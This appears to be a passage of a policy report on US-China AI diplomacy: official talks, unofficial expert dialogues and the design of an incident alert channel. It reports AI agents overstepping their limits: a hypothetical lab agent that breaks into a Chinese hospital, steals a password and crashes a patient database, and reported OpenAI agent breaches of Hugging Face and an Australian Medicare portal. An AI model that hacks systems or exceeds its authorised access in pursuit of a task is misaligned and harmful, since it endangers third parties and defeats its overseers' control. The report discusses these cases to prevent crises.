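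By 6 December neither government appeared to have published an account of the exchange, a list of participants or a new date. Officials may have held it on the margins of the Shenzhen summit without announcing it, or it may have slipped. The public record does not show which. Several other basic facts also remain undisclosed:

- who handles AI for each side below Bessent and He, and which Chinese ministry leads on technical questions;
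- what the two delegations said to each other about cyberattacks or distillation in New York;
- which incidents would justify an alert, and who would decide;
- who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, two gaps that EconoTimes noted in mid-November;
- whether a signed document lies behind the two announcements.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Governments do not usually publish the phone numbers of their crisis lines, and He and Bessent may speak more frankly if they expect their conversations to stay private. But confirming that a meeting took place would do no harm. Until one government does so, outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides are holding a working dialogue or have only announced one.

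### What each side wants

Press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources, identify three of Washington's priorities for September: AI-directed cyberattacks, distillation, and what would happen when a Chinese laboratory built a model as capable as Mythos.

Distillation is the hardest of these to settle. Huxiu reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of it: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day that the country's progress in AI came from its own efforts, and urged Washington to stop making groundless accusations. American developers can block accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions to their models, but they have no power over the companies behind those accounts. The Chinese government has that power, but promising to use it would come close to admitting that the accusations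 were true.

Washington can present distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A distilled copy may gain much of the original model's skill at finding software flaws without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Chinese officials are unlikely to see it that way, because the obvious remedy would also protect the lead of American companies.

A Chinese equivalent of Mythos raises a similar difficulty. Washington would presumably like Beijing to prevent or delay the release of its weights, and Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer can delay a release. But Chinese officials, who had failed to get access to Mythos, could fairly object that Washington was asking China to withhold its best models from the world while American companies shared theirs with a chosen group of mostly American firms.

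Beijing's oldest request is for looser chip controls. Trading looser controls for promises on AI safety, a deal sometimes called "chips for safety", would give each side something it wanted. Carnegie argues that Washington should reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024, and thinks that a grand bargain to end the AI competition would be neither realistic nor desirable. The exchange would also be very unequal, because chips keep working for years after delivery and Washington could not take them back if a Chinese laboratory later dropped its safety measures. Washington might not even find out, since outsiders cannot easily check how a company tests its models.

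Greer said after the New York talks that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had not been on the agenda, according to Huxiu. Leaving them out, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, makes the discussion calmer but excludes the main thing China wanted from the Geneva talks. Beijing may have kept a way to raise them again, because the agreed scope covers the "benefits" of AI as well as its risks. A Chinese negotiator could argue that a country needs to be able to buy chips to enjoy those benefits.

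China also wants to stop Washington from setting the standards alone. At a Foreign Ministry briefing on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the new arrangement looked more American than Chinese, because China had long argued for broad rules among many countries while the United States preferred a narrow focus on safety and warnings. Guo did not dispute the comparison, but said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to stay in touch with the United States through the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

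Guo's colleague Mao Ning took a similar line on 16 November, when a reporter asked about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Mao said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles around it (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Beijing appears to treat the AI Dialogue as one useful forum among several. This matters for Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices, because China would probably resist any suggestion that American tests should become the common standard.

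Huxiu links the incident channel to an American intelligence error that CNN reported on 18 September, two days before the New York talks opened. According to CNN, an analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship before a senior analyst noticed the error. The two governments had been planning talks since at least July, and neither has linked the channel to the ship, so the case may not explain how the channel came about, though it illustrates why one might be useful.

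### Talks in the hands of trade negotiators

The State Department, which helped lead the Geneva delegation, would normally handle a subject like this. Huxiu interprets the choice of the Treasury as a sign that Washington sees AI accidents as an economic danger. The Treasury may simply have been chosen because Bessent already met He regularly and had proposed the alert system himself.

The arrangement has advantages. After the single meeting in Geneva, the officials had no fixed occasion to meet again. The trade talks had reached their eighth round by September 2026, and the people who lead them can take a proposal straight to their presidents. The Treasury also has some responsibility for cyber defence. It oversees the protection of American banks against hackers and administers sanctions on foreign hackers. In January 2025 it sanctioned a company in Sichuan over the Salt Typhoon attacks.

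But the talks have limited time for AI because they also cover other subjects. In New York the negotiators also dealt with tariff cuts, the boards of trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier deal from Kuala Lumpur. The whole session lasted eight hours, according to Huxiu. That is enough time to agree that AI incidents are worrying, but far too little to agree on how an engineer should judge whether an agent in a power company's network has escaped from a test or is working for a foreign government.

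Trade negotiators also lack the expertise for such questions. CAISI tests frontier models for the US government, and in China the work involves the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the security services. Bessent and He could bring in people from these bodies, but neither government has said that they have. In Geneva, one side sent technical experts and the other sent diplomats. A dialogue between a finance minister and a vice-premier for trade could have no technical experts on either side.

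A more serious risk is that AI becomes a bargaining chip. Officials who also negotiate tariffs may offer help with AI incidents in return for lower tariffs, or withhold that help in response to a new restriction. An alert about an escaped agent is useful only if it comes at once, regardless of how the trade talks are going. Both governments could reduce this risk by giving the channel to a technical or security office and leaving the wider dialogue with Bessent and He. The September texts would allow that, since they present the dialogue and the channel as separate agreements. However, the Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that follow-up work would continue under the trade mechanism.

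The link to trade also exposes the AI talks to disputes unrelated to AI. The cyber dialogue of 2015 lapsed as relations worsened, and trade restrictions were again a point of dispute on the call of 6 November, when China protested about American measures. The trade track has continued so far, and Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen less than two weeks after the call.

### Who gains from talking

Sceptics in Washington suspect that Beijing uses safety talks to seek advantage. Their best evidence is the Geneva meeting on AI risks, which the Chinese delegation attended hoping to loosen chip controls. They also worry that regular talks present China as America's equal in AI, and that American officials who want the next round to go well may hesitate to impose new controls or accuse Chinese companies of theft.

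The record since May gives this last worry little support. The American agencies made their distillation accusations twelve days before the New York meeting, and the agreement on AI supply chains became public just before the Shenzhen summit. The talks did not prevent either step. The September texts also give China nothing on chips. Washington may have shelved other measures without announcing it, which an outsider could not easily detect. But on the public evidence, China has gained recognition and a regular hearing, and no material concession.

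Former US officials have taken both sides of this argument. Carnegie counts some of them among those with "appropriate skepticism" about official dialogue. Others argue that it is worthwhile because Washington learns from talks whatever Beijing's motives are. Even at Geneva, Beijing's choice of diplomats to lead its delegation suggested that it regarded AI partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had climate talks. American officials who noticed this could prepare differently for the next meeting.

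Such lessons can be misleading, as with the doubtful claim that Chinese leaders have faith in their internet firewall. A delegation may say what it wants its visitors to believe, or may not know what its own security services think. When American officials explain which AI incidents they fear most, they also show Chinese officials where the United States thinks it is weak.

On balance the case for talking is stronger, mainly because the two governments have so far only exchanged views on risks, which commits neither to anything and lets each decide what to hold back. The calculation would change if Washington offered chips or model access, or if officials began to exchange details of unpatched flaws.

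Kelly and colleagues argue that the US and China should make a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. That requires regular meetings between the people who would handle such a crisis, so the list of attendees is the most useful thing either government could publish about the next round. If the Chinese delegation included engineers from the internet regulator or the industry ministry, Beijing would be showing more interest in the technical problem than it did in Geneva. Sending only trade officials would strengthen the suspicion that it wants to talk about chips. The American delegation can be judged the same way, and Washington has so far named only Bessent and Greer.

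## Unofficial talks between experts

American and Chinese experts have discussed AI with each other far more often than their governments have. By June 2026, one group of scholars and former officials had met 14 times, while the two governments had held only one official meeting on AI, in Geneva.

### What experts can do that officials cannot

The simplest advantage of unofficial talks is that outside experts have more time than officials. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that serving officials cannot sit through 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies, so they hope outsiders will. The September session in New York, which had to fit both AI and tariffs into eight hours, supports his point.

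Experts can also make mistakes with fewer consequences than officials can. If an American official proposes a definition of "AI incident", Chinese officials will treat it as an opening bid and look for how it might disadvantage China. A professor can propose the same definition and drop it later that day.

Experts also use unofficial talks to run exercises. In 2011 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) in Beijing ran two cyber exercises that officials from both countries joined, as The Guardian reported the next year. In the first, each side described how it would respond to a sophisticated computer virus. In the second, the organisers added that the other country had launched the attack. James Lewis, who led the American side, said the first had gone well and the second less well.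 The two sides could cooperate against an unknown attacker, but found it harder when the attacker was the other country. Experts have since run simulations about AI too, which China-US Focus rates as especially valuable.

Finally, unofficial talks can carry messages that a government can deny sending. Suppose Beijing would accept an alert line run by its industry ministry but not one run by its security services. A Chinese scholar who knows this could suggest the ministry-run line as a personal idea, and an American participant could mention it to someone at the Treasury. If Washington dislikes the idea, Beijing can say it never proposed it. But the American cannot be sure whether the scholar was speaking for anyone else.

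### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The best documented of these dialogues began in October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded it. The American participants include Edelman and Ryan Hass, who worked on China in Barack Obama's White House, and the Chinese participants include Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre. The dialogue has produced three reports on terminology, and each team has published its own research.

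The group started with military questions, and none of the first six terms in its glossary was specific to cyberattacks. But in spring 2024, Brookings recommended that the coming official talks examine how AI could help attackers hit hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, power grids and air traffic control. By summer 2026, Hass thought AI's effect on cyber threats and critical infrastructure was among the two governments' greatest concerns.

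The dialogue's publications on cyber matters are mainly essays by individual members, such as Kyle Chan's on criminals with thousands of agents and Xiao's on accidents that look like attacks. They help show where the two sides' experts agree, but they do not commit the two institutes, let alone the governments, to a common position.

### Mundie's channel and the April visit

Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former chief research and strategy officer, co-chairs a separate channel that both governments have reportedly relied on. He also wrote *Genesis*, a book on AI, with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt. The Chinese participants come from Tsinghua University and major AI companies. According to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, people involved told the Wall Street Journal that the talks cover the safety of frontier models, technical guardrails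 and strategic stability.

The channel benefits from including companies, because they are the ones who would notice an escaped agent or a customer planning an attack. Its only publicly known contribution on cyber issues is Mundie's proposal that the two countries jointly monitor AI agents, which TNW took from Nikkei. The channel seems to have published no agreed text, list of members or starting date. "Leaned on" could mean that officials use it to pass messages, or only that they occasionally ask Mundie for a briefing.

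The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has been more open about its part. In April 2026, the institute's Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent and White House cyber official, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing with Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes their talks at two conferences, one at Fudan University and one in Beijing, and their private meetings with researchers, company representatives and officials. They planned to continue the discussions at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July.

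Their subject was loss of control. Kelly presented a method borrowed from intelligence work, in which analysts decide in advance which signs would precede a disaster and then watch for them. Before an invasion, for example, an army might move fuel and blood supplies towards the border. The trip produced no joint text and nothing specifically on cyberattacks, but the method applies to cyberattacks too. An agreed list of warning signs might have helped OpenAI's managers see the Hugging Face break-in coming.

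### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, bring together computer scientists and some governance experts from China, the West and elsewhere. The conveners include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group first met near Oxford in October 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Unlike Mundie's channel, the dialogues produce signed public statements.

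Two of those statements are relevant to cyber defence. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" for AI, including one that no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm. This is stricter than a ban on such attacks because it rules out the capability itself. Developers have arguably already crossed this line with Kimi K3, given what British and American testers found, but nobody stopped the model's release for that reason.

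In Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to agree on preparations for AI emergencies, including arrangements for reporting incidents. Two years later, the US and China agreed to set up the incident channel.

### Whether ideas reached governments

The idea for the channel had many sources besides the scientists, so its adoption is weak evidence that any one of them inspired it. In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues recommended stronger communication about major AI incidents, and analysts had told the Wall Street Journal much the same in May. An AI incidents hotline was already a familiar enough idea in 2024 for China-US Focus to argue against it.

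The strongest case that the talks influenced governments concerns nuclear weapons. By spring 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi said so together that November. The United States had already adopted that rule for its own weapons in 2022 and had publicly invited China to follow, so American officials did not need to learn it from the dialogue. They may have learned from it that well-connected Chinese experts would accept the rule. This would have been useful to know before asking Xi, but no public document shows that anyone passed it on or that it affected the result.

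In the June 2026 collection, Sun suggested that the two countries extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and use unofficial talks to work out which ones. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions five months later. The timing is again consistent with experts having influenced the governments, but the Pentagon already had its own long-standing policy on human judgement over weapons.

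The evidence is weaker for the claim, made in a Tech Policy Press article, that the Brookings-Tsinghua talks helped lay the groundwork for the 2024 Geneva meeting. The talks may have helped make such a meeting thinkable. But Hass, who took part in them, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, which suggests that officials made poor use of any groundwork the experts had laid.

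Similar wording is also weak evidence of the scientists' influence. Roytburg (2026) noticed in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI "under human control" a day after Bengio and others had used very similar language at the UN Security Council. But Xi had already used the phrase in Shanghai in July, as Xiao records, and a Chinese government proposal on AI governance contained it as early as October 2023, the month the scientists first met.

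The clearest documented link between expert talks and a government decision on cyber matters comes from a more official kind of group. Edelman compares track two talks to the UN's groups of governmental experts on cybersecurity, on which he worked, because governments could adopt or ignore what those groups wrote. One of the groups, which had American and Chinese members, proposed in 2015 that states should not deliberately damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Obama and Xi announced their cyber agreement that September, and according to the White House text, both countries welcomed the group's report. This link is documented because governments nominated the experts and the group reported to the UN. No comparable record connects any of the unofficial AI talks to a government decision on cyberattacks.

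### Who is in the room

Experts who choose to attend talks on runaway AI are likely to be more worried about it than officials who do not. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks, says that the two sides understand "AI safety" very differently. It says Chinese policymakers and companies mostly have in mind existing practical problems, such as American chip restrictions, model registration rules and content control. An American who hears a Tsinghua professor agree about the risk of losing control of AI could easily overestimate how much of the Chinese government agrees too.

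Chinese institutes also have close ties to the state. Fu Ying, the founding head of the Tsinghua centre, is a former vice foreign minister. She urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China, three months before the two presidents agreed to resume official talks. CICIR is closer still, since American analysts generally describe it as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, the agency that Washington links to Salt Typhoon. People with such connections are good at carrying messages but less useful as independent sources on what Chinese hackers do. They may also pass on anything an American tells them about weaknesses in American defences.

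The Americans have the opposite problem, in that their own government may not listen to them. Hass and Edelman both served under Obama, so they may have little access to Trump's Treasury. An analyst quoted in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* also said that senior Western figures had become increasingly difficult to engage on AI with China. Xiao complains that researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to meet, and wants meetings held online or in third countries so that people can attend without worrying that it will make their next visa harder to get.

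Xiao also identifies an "expertise-authority gap" between the companies, universities and specialist groups that know most about the dangers of frontier models and the governments that have the power to act. Bringing companies into the talks narrows this gap, and the Chinese side already does so to some extent. Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast episode with veterans of track two, included a guest from Alibaba's research institute and covered what industry can contribute from first-hand experience.

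But American industry has no single view to bring to these talks. Roytburg reported that on 23 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Amodei wanted to start with small agreements that every country could accept, then add ways to verify them and a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face told the same meeting that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not side with Amodei and Altman either. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification would be easiest for a few rich companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models.

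An unofficial group that included only Anthropic and OpenAI might tell its Chinese guests that American companies favour strict testing before release. Chinese companies that publish open-weight models would take this as a proposal to restrict their business, and could reply that Delangue, the chief executive of an American company, disagrees.

Secrecy makes all of this harder to assess. A participant in another series, which met in Thailand at about the time of the 2024 Geneva talks, told DefenseScoop (2024) that the whole point of track two was open and candid discussion, and few people are candid on the record. Secrecy also lets organisers hint at influence without showing any, and makes it hard to disprove sceptics who call the meetings a waste of money.

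Experts can talk off the record and still publish what they agreed and who took part. In October 2025, American and Chinese delegates met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. They spoke off the record, then published the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which lists everyone in both delegations. The groups that discuss AI and cyberattacks could do the same after each round. Mundie's channel might reasonably refuse if governments really do use it to pass messages they want to be able to deny.

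## How an alert line for AI incidents would work

An incident channel lets one government tell another, quickly and in an agreed form, that an AI system has caused serious trouble across a border or may soon do so. It needs people on duty in both capitals, a secure way to send messages, and rules about when to send them. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel but have not published any of these arrangements.

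Governments already have other ways to reach each other. A leaders' hotline lets two presidents bargain or give assurances in a crisis. A military line connects defence officials, who mostly discuss ships, aircraft and troops. Specialists can also routinely exchange technical warnings, such as a list of internet addresses that a criminal gang has been using. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes this kind of information sharing from reporting a particular incident and from responding to one. The incident channel is for reporting, so an official could use it to describe an escaped AI agent without involving a president.

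In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to make accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous. It would not slow either country's AI development or change which one leads, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. This makes it easy to agree to, but also lets either side ignore it without penalty when an alert would be embarrassing.

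### What the two governments have to decide

Elmgren and Koh give the most detailed public design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy after the May summit. The table compares their provisional proposal with what the governments have made public.

| Choice | Publicly settled | Elmgren and Koh's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Only that it must be "serious" | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
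| Who may send an alert | Either government | Either government, through civilian agencies |
| How soon | Promptly, with no deadline | Fast enough for time-sensitive events, with no deadline |
| What it must contain | Nothing | Technical facts in a standard form, without attribution |
| Who answers | Nothing | The State Department with CAISI, and China's Foreign Ministry with its internet regulator |
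| What the receiver may do with it | Nothing | No enforceable commitments |

Only the second choice is settled, and not completely. According to EconoTimes, Bessent spoke of each government reporting serious incidents that involve its own models. That covers an American company's runaway agent. It is less clear whether Beijing would have to report a gang in a third country that had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, and Beijing would probably not know about the gang.

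Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to answer the line because China tends to cut military contacts first in a political quarrel. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Each proposal makes sense for the cases it addresses, and the two governments could have both lines. The civilian line seems more urgent because most of the runaway agents seen so far came from companies and broke into civilian systems.

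The civilian design also has a weakness. Elmgren and Koh would use other channels for clearly hostile incidents that investigators have traced to a state, but the victim of an escaped agent does not know at first whether a state is behind it. The civilian channel therefore has to carry questions as well as alerts, so that an official can ask "is this yours?" before deciding which kind of incident it is.

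### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

In an invented case, an American laboratory is testing an unreleased model with some of its safeguards switched off. It is Friday evening in California and Saturday morning in China. The laboratory has asked an agent to research infection rates in large hospitals. The agent cannot find the figures on public websites, so it breaks into a hospital in Chengdu through an unpatched remote-access program and copies an administrator's password. It then sends so many requests to the patient database that the system stops responding. Doctors lose access to records for three hours, and the hospital turns ambulances away.

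The hospital's engineers find a stolen password, some common hacking tools and traffic from servers rented from an American cloud company. Nobody has demanded money, so an ordinary extortion gang is unlikely. The intrusion looks like espionage if the hospital treats army officers, but if the agent has also opened the system that controls the oxygen supply, the intrusion looks like pre-positioning for a later attack. American agencies drew a similar conclusion about Volt Typhoon from similar clues.

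Suppose first that there is no alert. Chinese diplomats protest on Monday. American officials ask the NSA, which truthfully replies that it was not involved. The laboratory has not yet noticed that anything happened, so Washington denies responsibility. China's Ministry of State Security then publicly accuses the United States. In a worse version, Chinese hackers who already have access to an American hospital disrupt it in return, and American officials, who believe their own denial, see an unprovoked attack. When the laboratory finds the records ten days later, the true explanation sounds like an excuse to Chinese officials.

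After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Stella Biderman, the American head of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told The Washington Post, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI admitted responsibility. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* presents this uncertainty and Biderman's remark together as a plausible route to a crisis.

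Now suppose the laboratory notices on Saturday night and calls CAISI, and an American duty officer sends an alert within a few hours. A useful first message would briefly give the time the agent escaped, the internet addresses it used, how to recognise its activity, whether the laboratory had stopped it, and the name of an engineer to contact. It would also give the operation's status. Jiang suggests that a government could describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, and the last is the honest choice in the first hours. The Chinese duty officer passes the addresses to the internet regulator, which matches them to the hospital's records and blocks them. The hospital is still angry, but the Chinese government now has a way to check the American explanation.

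Chinese officials might not believe the alert. DefenseScoop described a role-playing exercise in which US and Chinese experts considered a case where one side's AI weapon had killed the other side's pilot by mistake. The participants quickly recognised that, in a tense relationship, nobody would believe it was an accident. In the hospital case, the Ministry of State Security could suspect that the NSA had been caught and had asked a friendly company to take the blame.

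Timing affects how believable an alert is. A spy agency gains little by reporting an intrusion that the victim has not found, because the report ends the operation. An alert that arrives before China complains is therefore fairly good evidence of an accident, while the same alert sent two days after the complaint is much weaker evidence. This is a reason to send alerts before all the facts are known.

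Either side could also exploit the alert. Chinese hackers could learn which flaw the agent had used and try it on American hospitals with the same software, so the first message should describe the agent's activity but not the flaw, which the software's maker should handle. Beijing could publish the message and call it a confession, or use it to demand the laboratory's internal records. If Washington expected that, its lawyers would delay every alert. The two governments could agree that sending an alert is not an admission of legal responsibility, and that the receiver will use it only for defence and keep it private for a set period.

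Washington could abuse the line too, by sending "still under investigation" to gain time for a deliberate operation. It could probably do so only once, since Beijing would not trust the next alert. The prospect of losing that trust is a decent deterrent in peacetime, but it would do little to prevent abuse on the eve of a war.

### Testing thresholds on the Medicare breach

Any sensible threshold would cover the hospital case. It is less clear whether one would cover a real case, the break-in at an Australian government health portal in June 2026.

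Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the incident through documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing billions of earlier runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, to say it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according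 to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Possible threshold | Did the breach meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A national security event, as in the first American proposal that Stanciuc reported | Unclear | The agent entered a government system but took nothing known to be sensitive |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | No | It read data and left a small test file |
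| Death or bodily injury | No | Nobody was hurt |
| Any break-in by an AI agent at a foreign government body or critical infrastructure | Yes | The entry alone is enough |

Three of the four thresholds would have let the US government stay silent, or at least argue that it could. Yet Albanese told Sam Altman of his "extreme concern", questioned the delay and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). Australia is a close American ally and the damage was slight, so a Chinese government that discovered a similar breach in one of its own health systems would be unlikely to react more calmly.

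A threshold based on harm would exclude much of what the alert line is meant to cover. An AI agent that has entered a power company's control system without disrupting it has harmed nobody, but it could easily start a crisis because it looks so much like pre-positioning for a later attack. A better test is whether the other government could reasonably mistake the incident for something its rival had ordered. A break-in at a ministry or a water company would usually pass that test, while edits to a hobbyists' wiki would not.

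The objection to a low threshold is that it produces too many alerts. Laboratories run a great many tests, and officials who receive a warning every week about a trivial escape will soon stop reading the warnings carefully. The two governments could sort alerts by urgency to deal with this. An agent still active in a hospital's systems would justify a message within hours, day or night. A break-in that ended two months ago could go into a written report within a few days.

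No reporting threshold would have led OpenAI to tell Australia promptly, because about 54 days passed between the break-in and the date by which the company had documented it. It sent its email 29 days later. If OpenAI had reported the breach as soon as it found out, the delay would have been only about a third shorter. OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

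The email then went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Australia had capable security staff and no reason to distrust the sender. A warning from an American company to a Chinese hospital could easily get lost in the same way, or look like phishing. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that OpenAI called in September for infrastructure operators and governments to set up secure channels for such warnings. A message from one government's duty officer to another's is slower to start but more likely to reach someone who will act on it.

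### What companies have to tell their governments

The US government can warn China about an escaped agent only if the laboratory has reported the escape to it. No general federal law requires laboratories to do this. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers events that kill or injure people, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach. The state office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. A New York law due to take effect in January 2027 sets a deadline of 72 hours.

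Other American rules apply to the hacked organisation. A 2022 federal law calls for critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, under rules that the agency had to write first. These reports help Washington learn about a Chinese AI agent in an American hospital's systems, but they don't cover incidents in which American agents get into Chinese hospitals.

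China's deadlines for victims are much shorter. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a fairly serious cyber incident, and most other network operators have had four. Chinese developers have looser reporting duties. Rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to report users who break the law with it, but exempt research and testing that the public cannot use. An agent that escaped from a private test at a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American utility might therefore go unreported in China, unless it also did damage there.

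In the hospital case these rules would work badly together, because Beijing could know about the intrusion by Saturday afternoon while Washington might not know for weeks. Any denial Washington made in the meantime would be sincere but wrong. The American duty officer needs to be able to answer "we don't know yet, and we are asking our laboratories", and needs a list of people to ask. CAISI is well placed to keep that list because it already has testing agreements with the main American developers.

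A reporting deadline also depends on the company recognising what it has seen. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A lawyer could argue either way about whether the company had "discovered" an incident that day. In October OpenAI disclosed two further incidents that it rated critical and had found only months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked the company how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits, and how many of those cases it had disclosed to anyone. An incident channel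 would need the same numbers from every large laboratory in both countries.

Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries' reporting systems are underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel anyway because waiting for mature systems could take too long. That seems right, provided neither government treats the other's silence as proof that nothing has happened.

### The record of earlier lines

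Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after both governments learned from the Cuban missile crisis that ordinary diplomacy was too slow. According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, Soviet diplomats in Washington had handed urgent messages for Moscow to a telegraph runner. The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested the link every hour by sending harmless passages of text.

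One early use of the hotline resembles an AI alert. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and told the Soviet leadership over the hotline that they were going only to investigate. The message reached Moscow before Soviet commanders could assume the aircraft had a more hostile purpose.

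The two countries did not agree on what they had to report until 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and risk a war. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche holds up the Cold War contacts as a model of crisis communication in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but argues that the United States and China have yet to agree which AI incidents call for a warning or how the side that receives one should react. Without that agreement, one side could misread a technical event as an attack even if the line worked perfectly.

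The Cold War history supports LaRoche on the need for criteria, but it also suggests that a line can be useful before they exist. Johnson sent his 1967 message four years before the agreement on nuclear accidents. Presidents could improvise because they could recognise a crisis without written criteria. A duty officer reading an odd laboratory report has less authority and less information, so an AI channel probably needs written criteria sooner than the hotline did.

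Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on a closer precedent in June 2013. They created a secure phone line between senior White House and Kremlin officials for cyber crises, allowed their nuclear risk reduction centres to pass urgent questions about cyber incidents at any hour, and arranged for technical teams to exchange information about malicious software. These arrangements separated political, urgent and routine contact, which an AI channel might otherwise mix up. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the nuclear centres to warn Moscow against interfering further in the presidential election. American officials described the reply as noncommittal. The message got through, but a government that has ordered an operation can still refuse to admit it.

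The American record with China is worse. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, according to Elmgren and Koh. The two armed forces have a separate defence telephone link, but calls on it require 48 hours' notice. It went unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the crisis over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon. The cybercrime hotline of 2015 faded along with the dialogue around it.

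Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes some of this to how the Chinese system makes decisions. In a passage that Baptista and Chen quoted, she says junior officers have little freedom to act, and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". If that is the main cause, a faster phone line would make no difference. China may also have left calls unanswered to show its displeasure.

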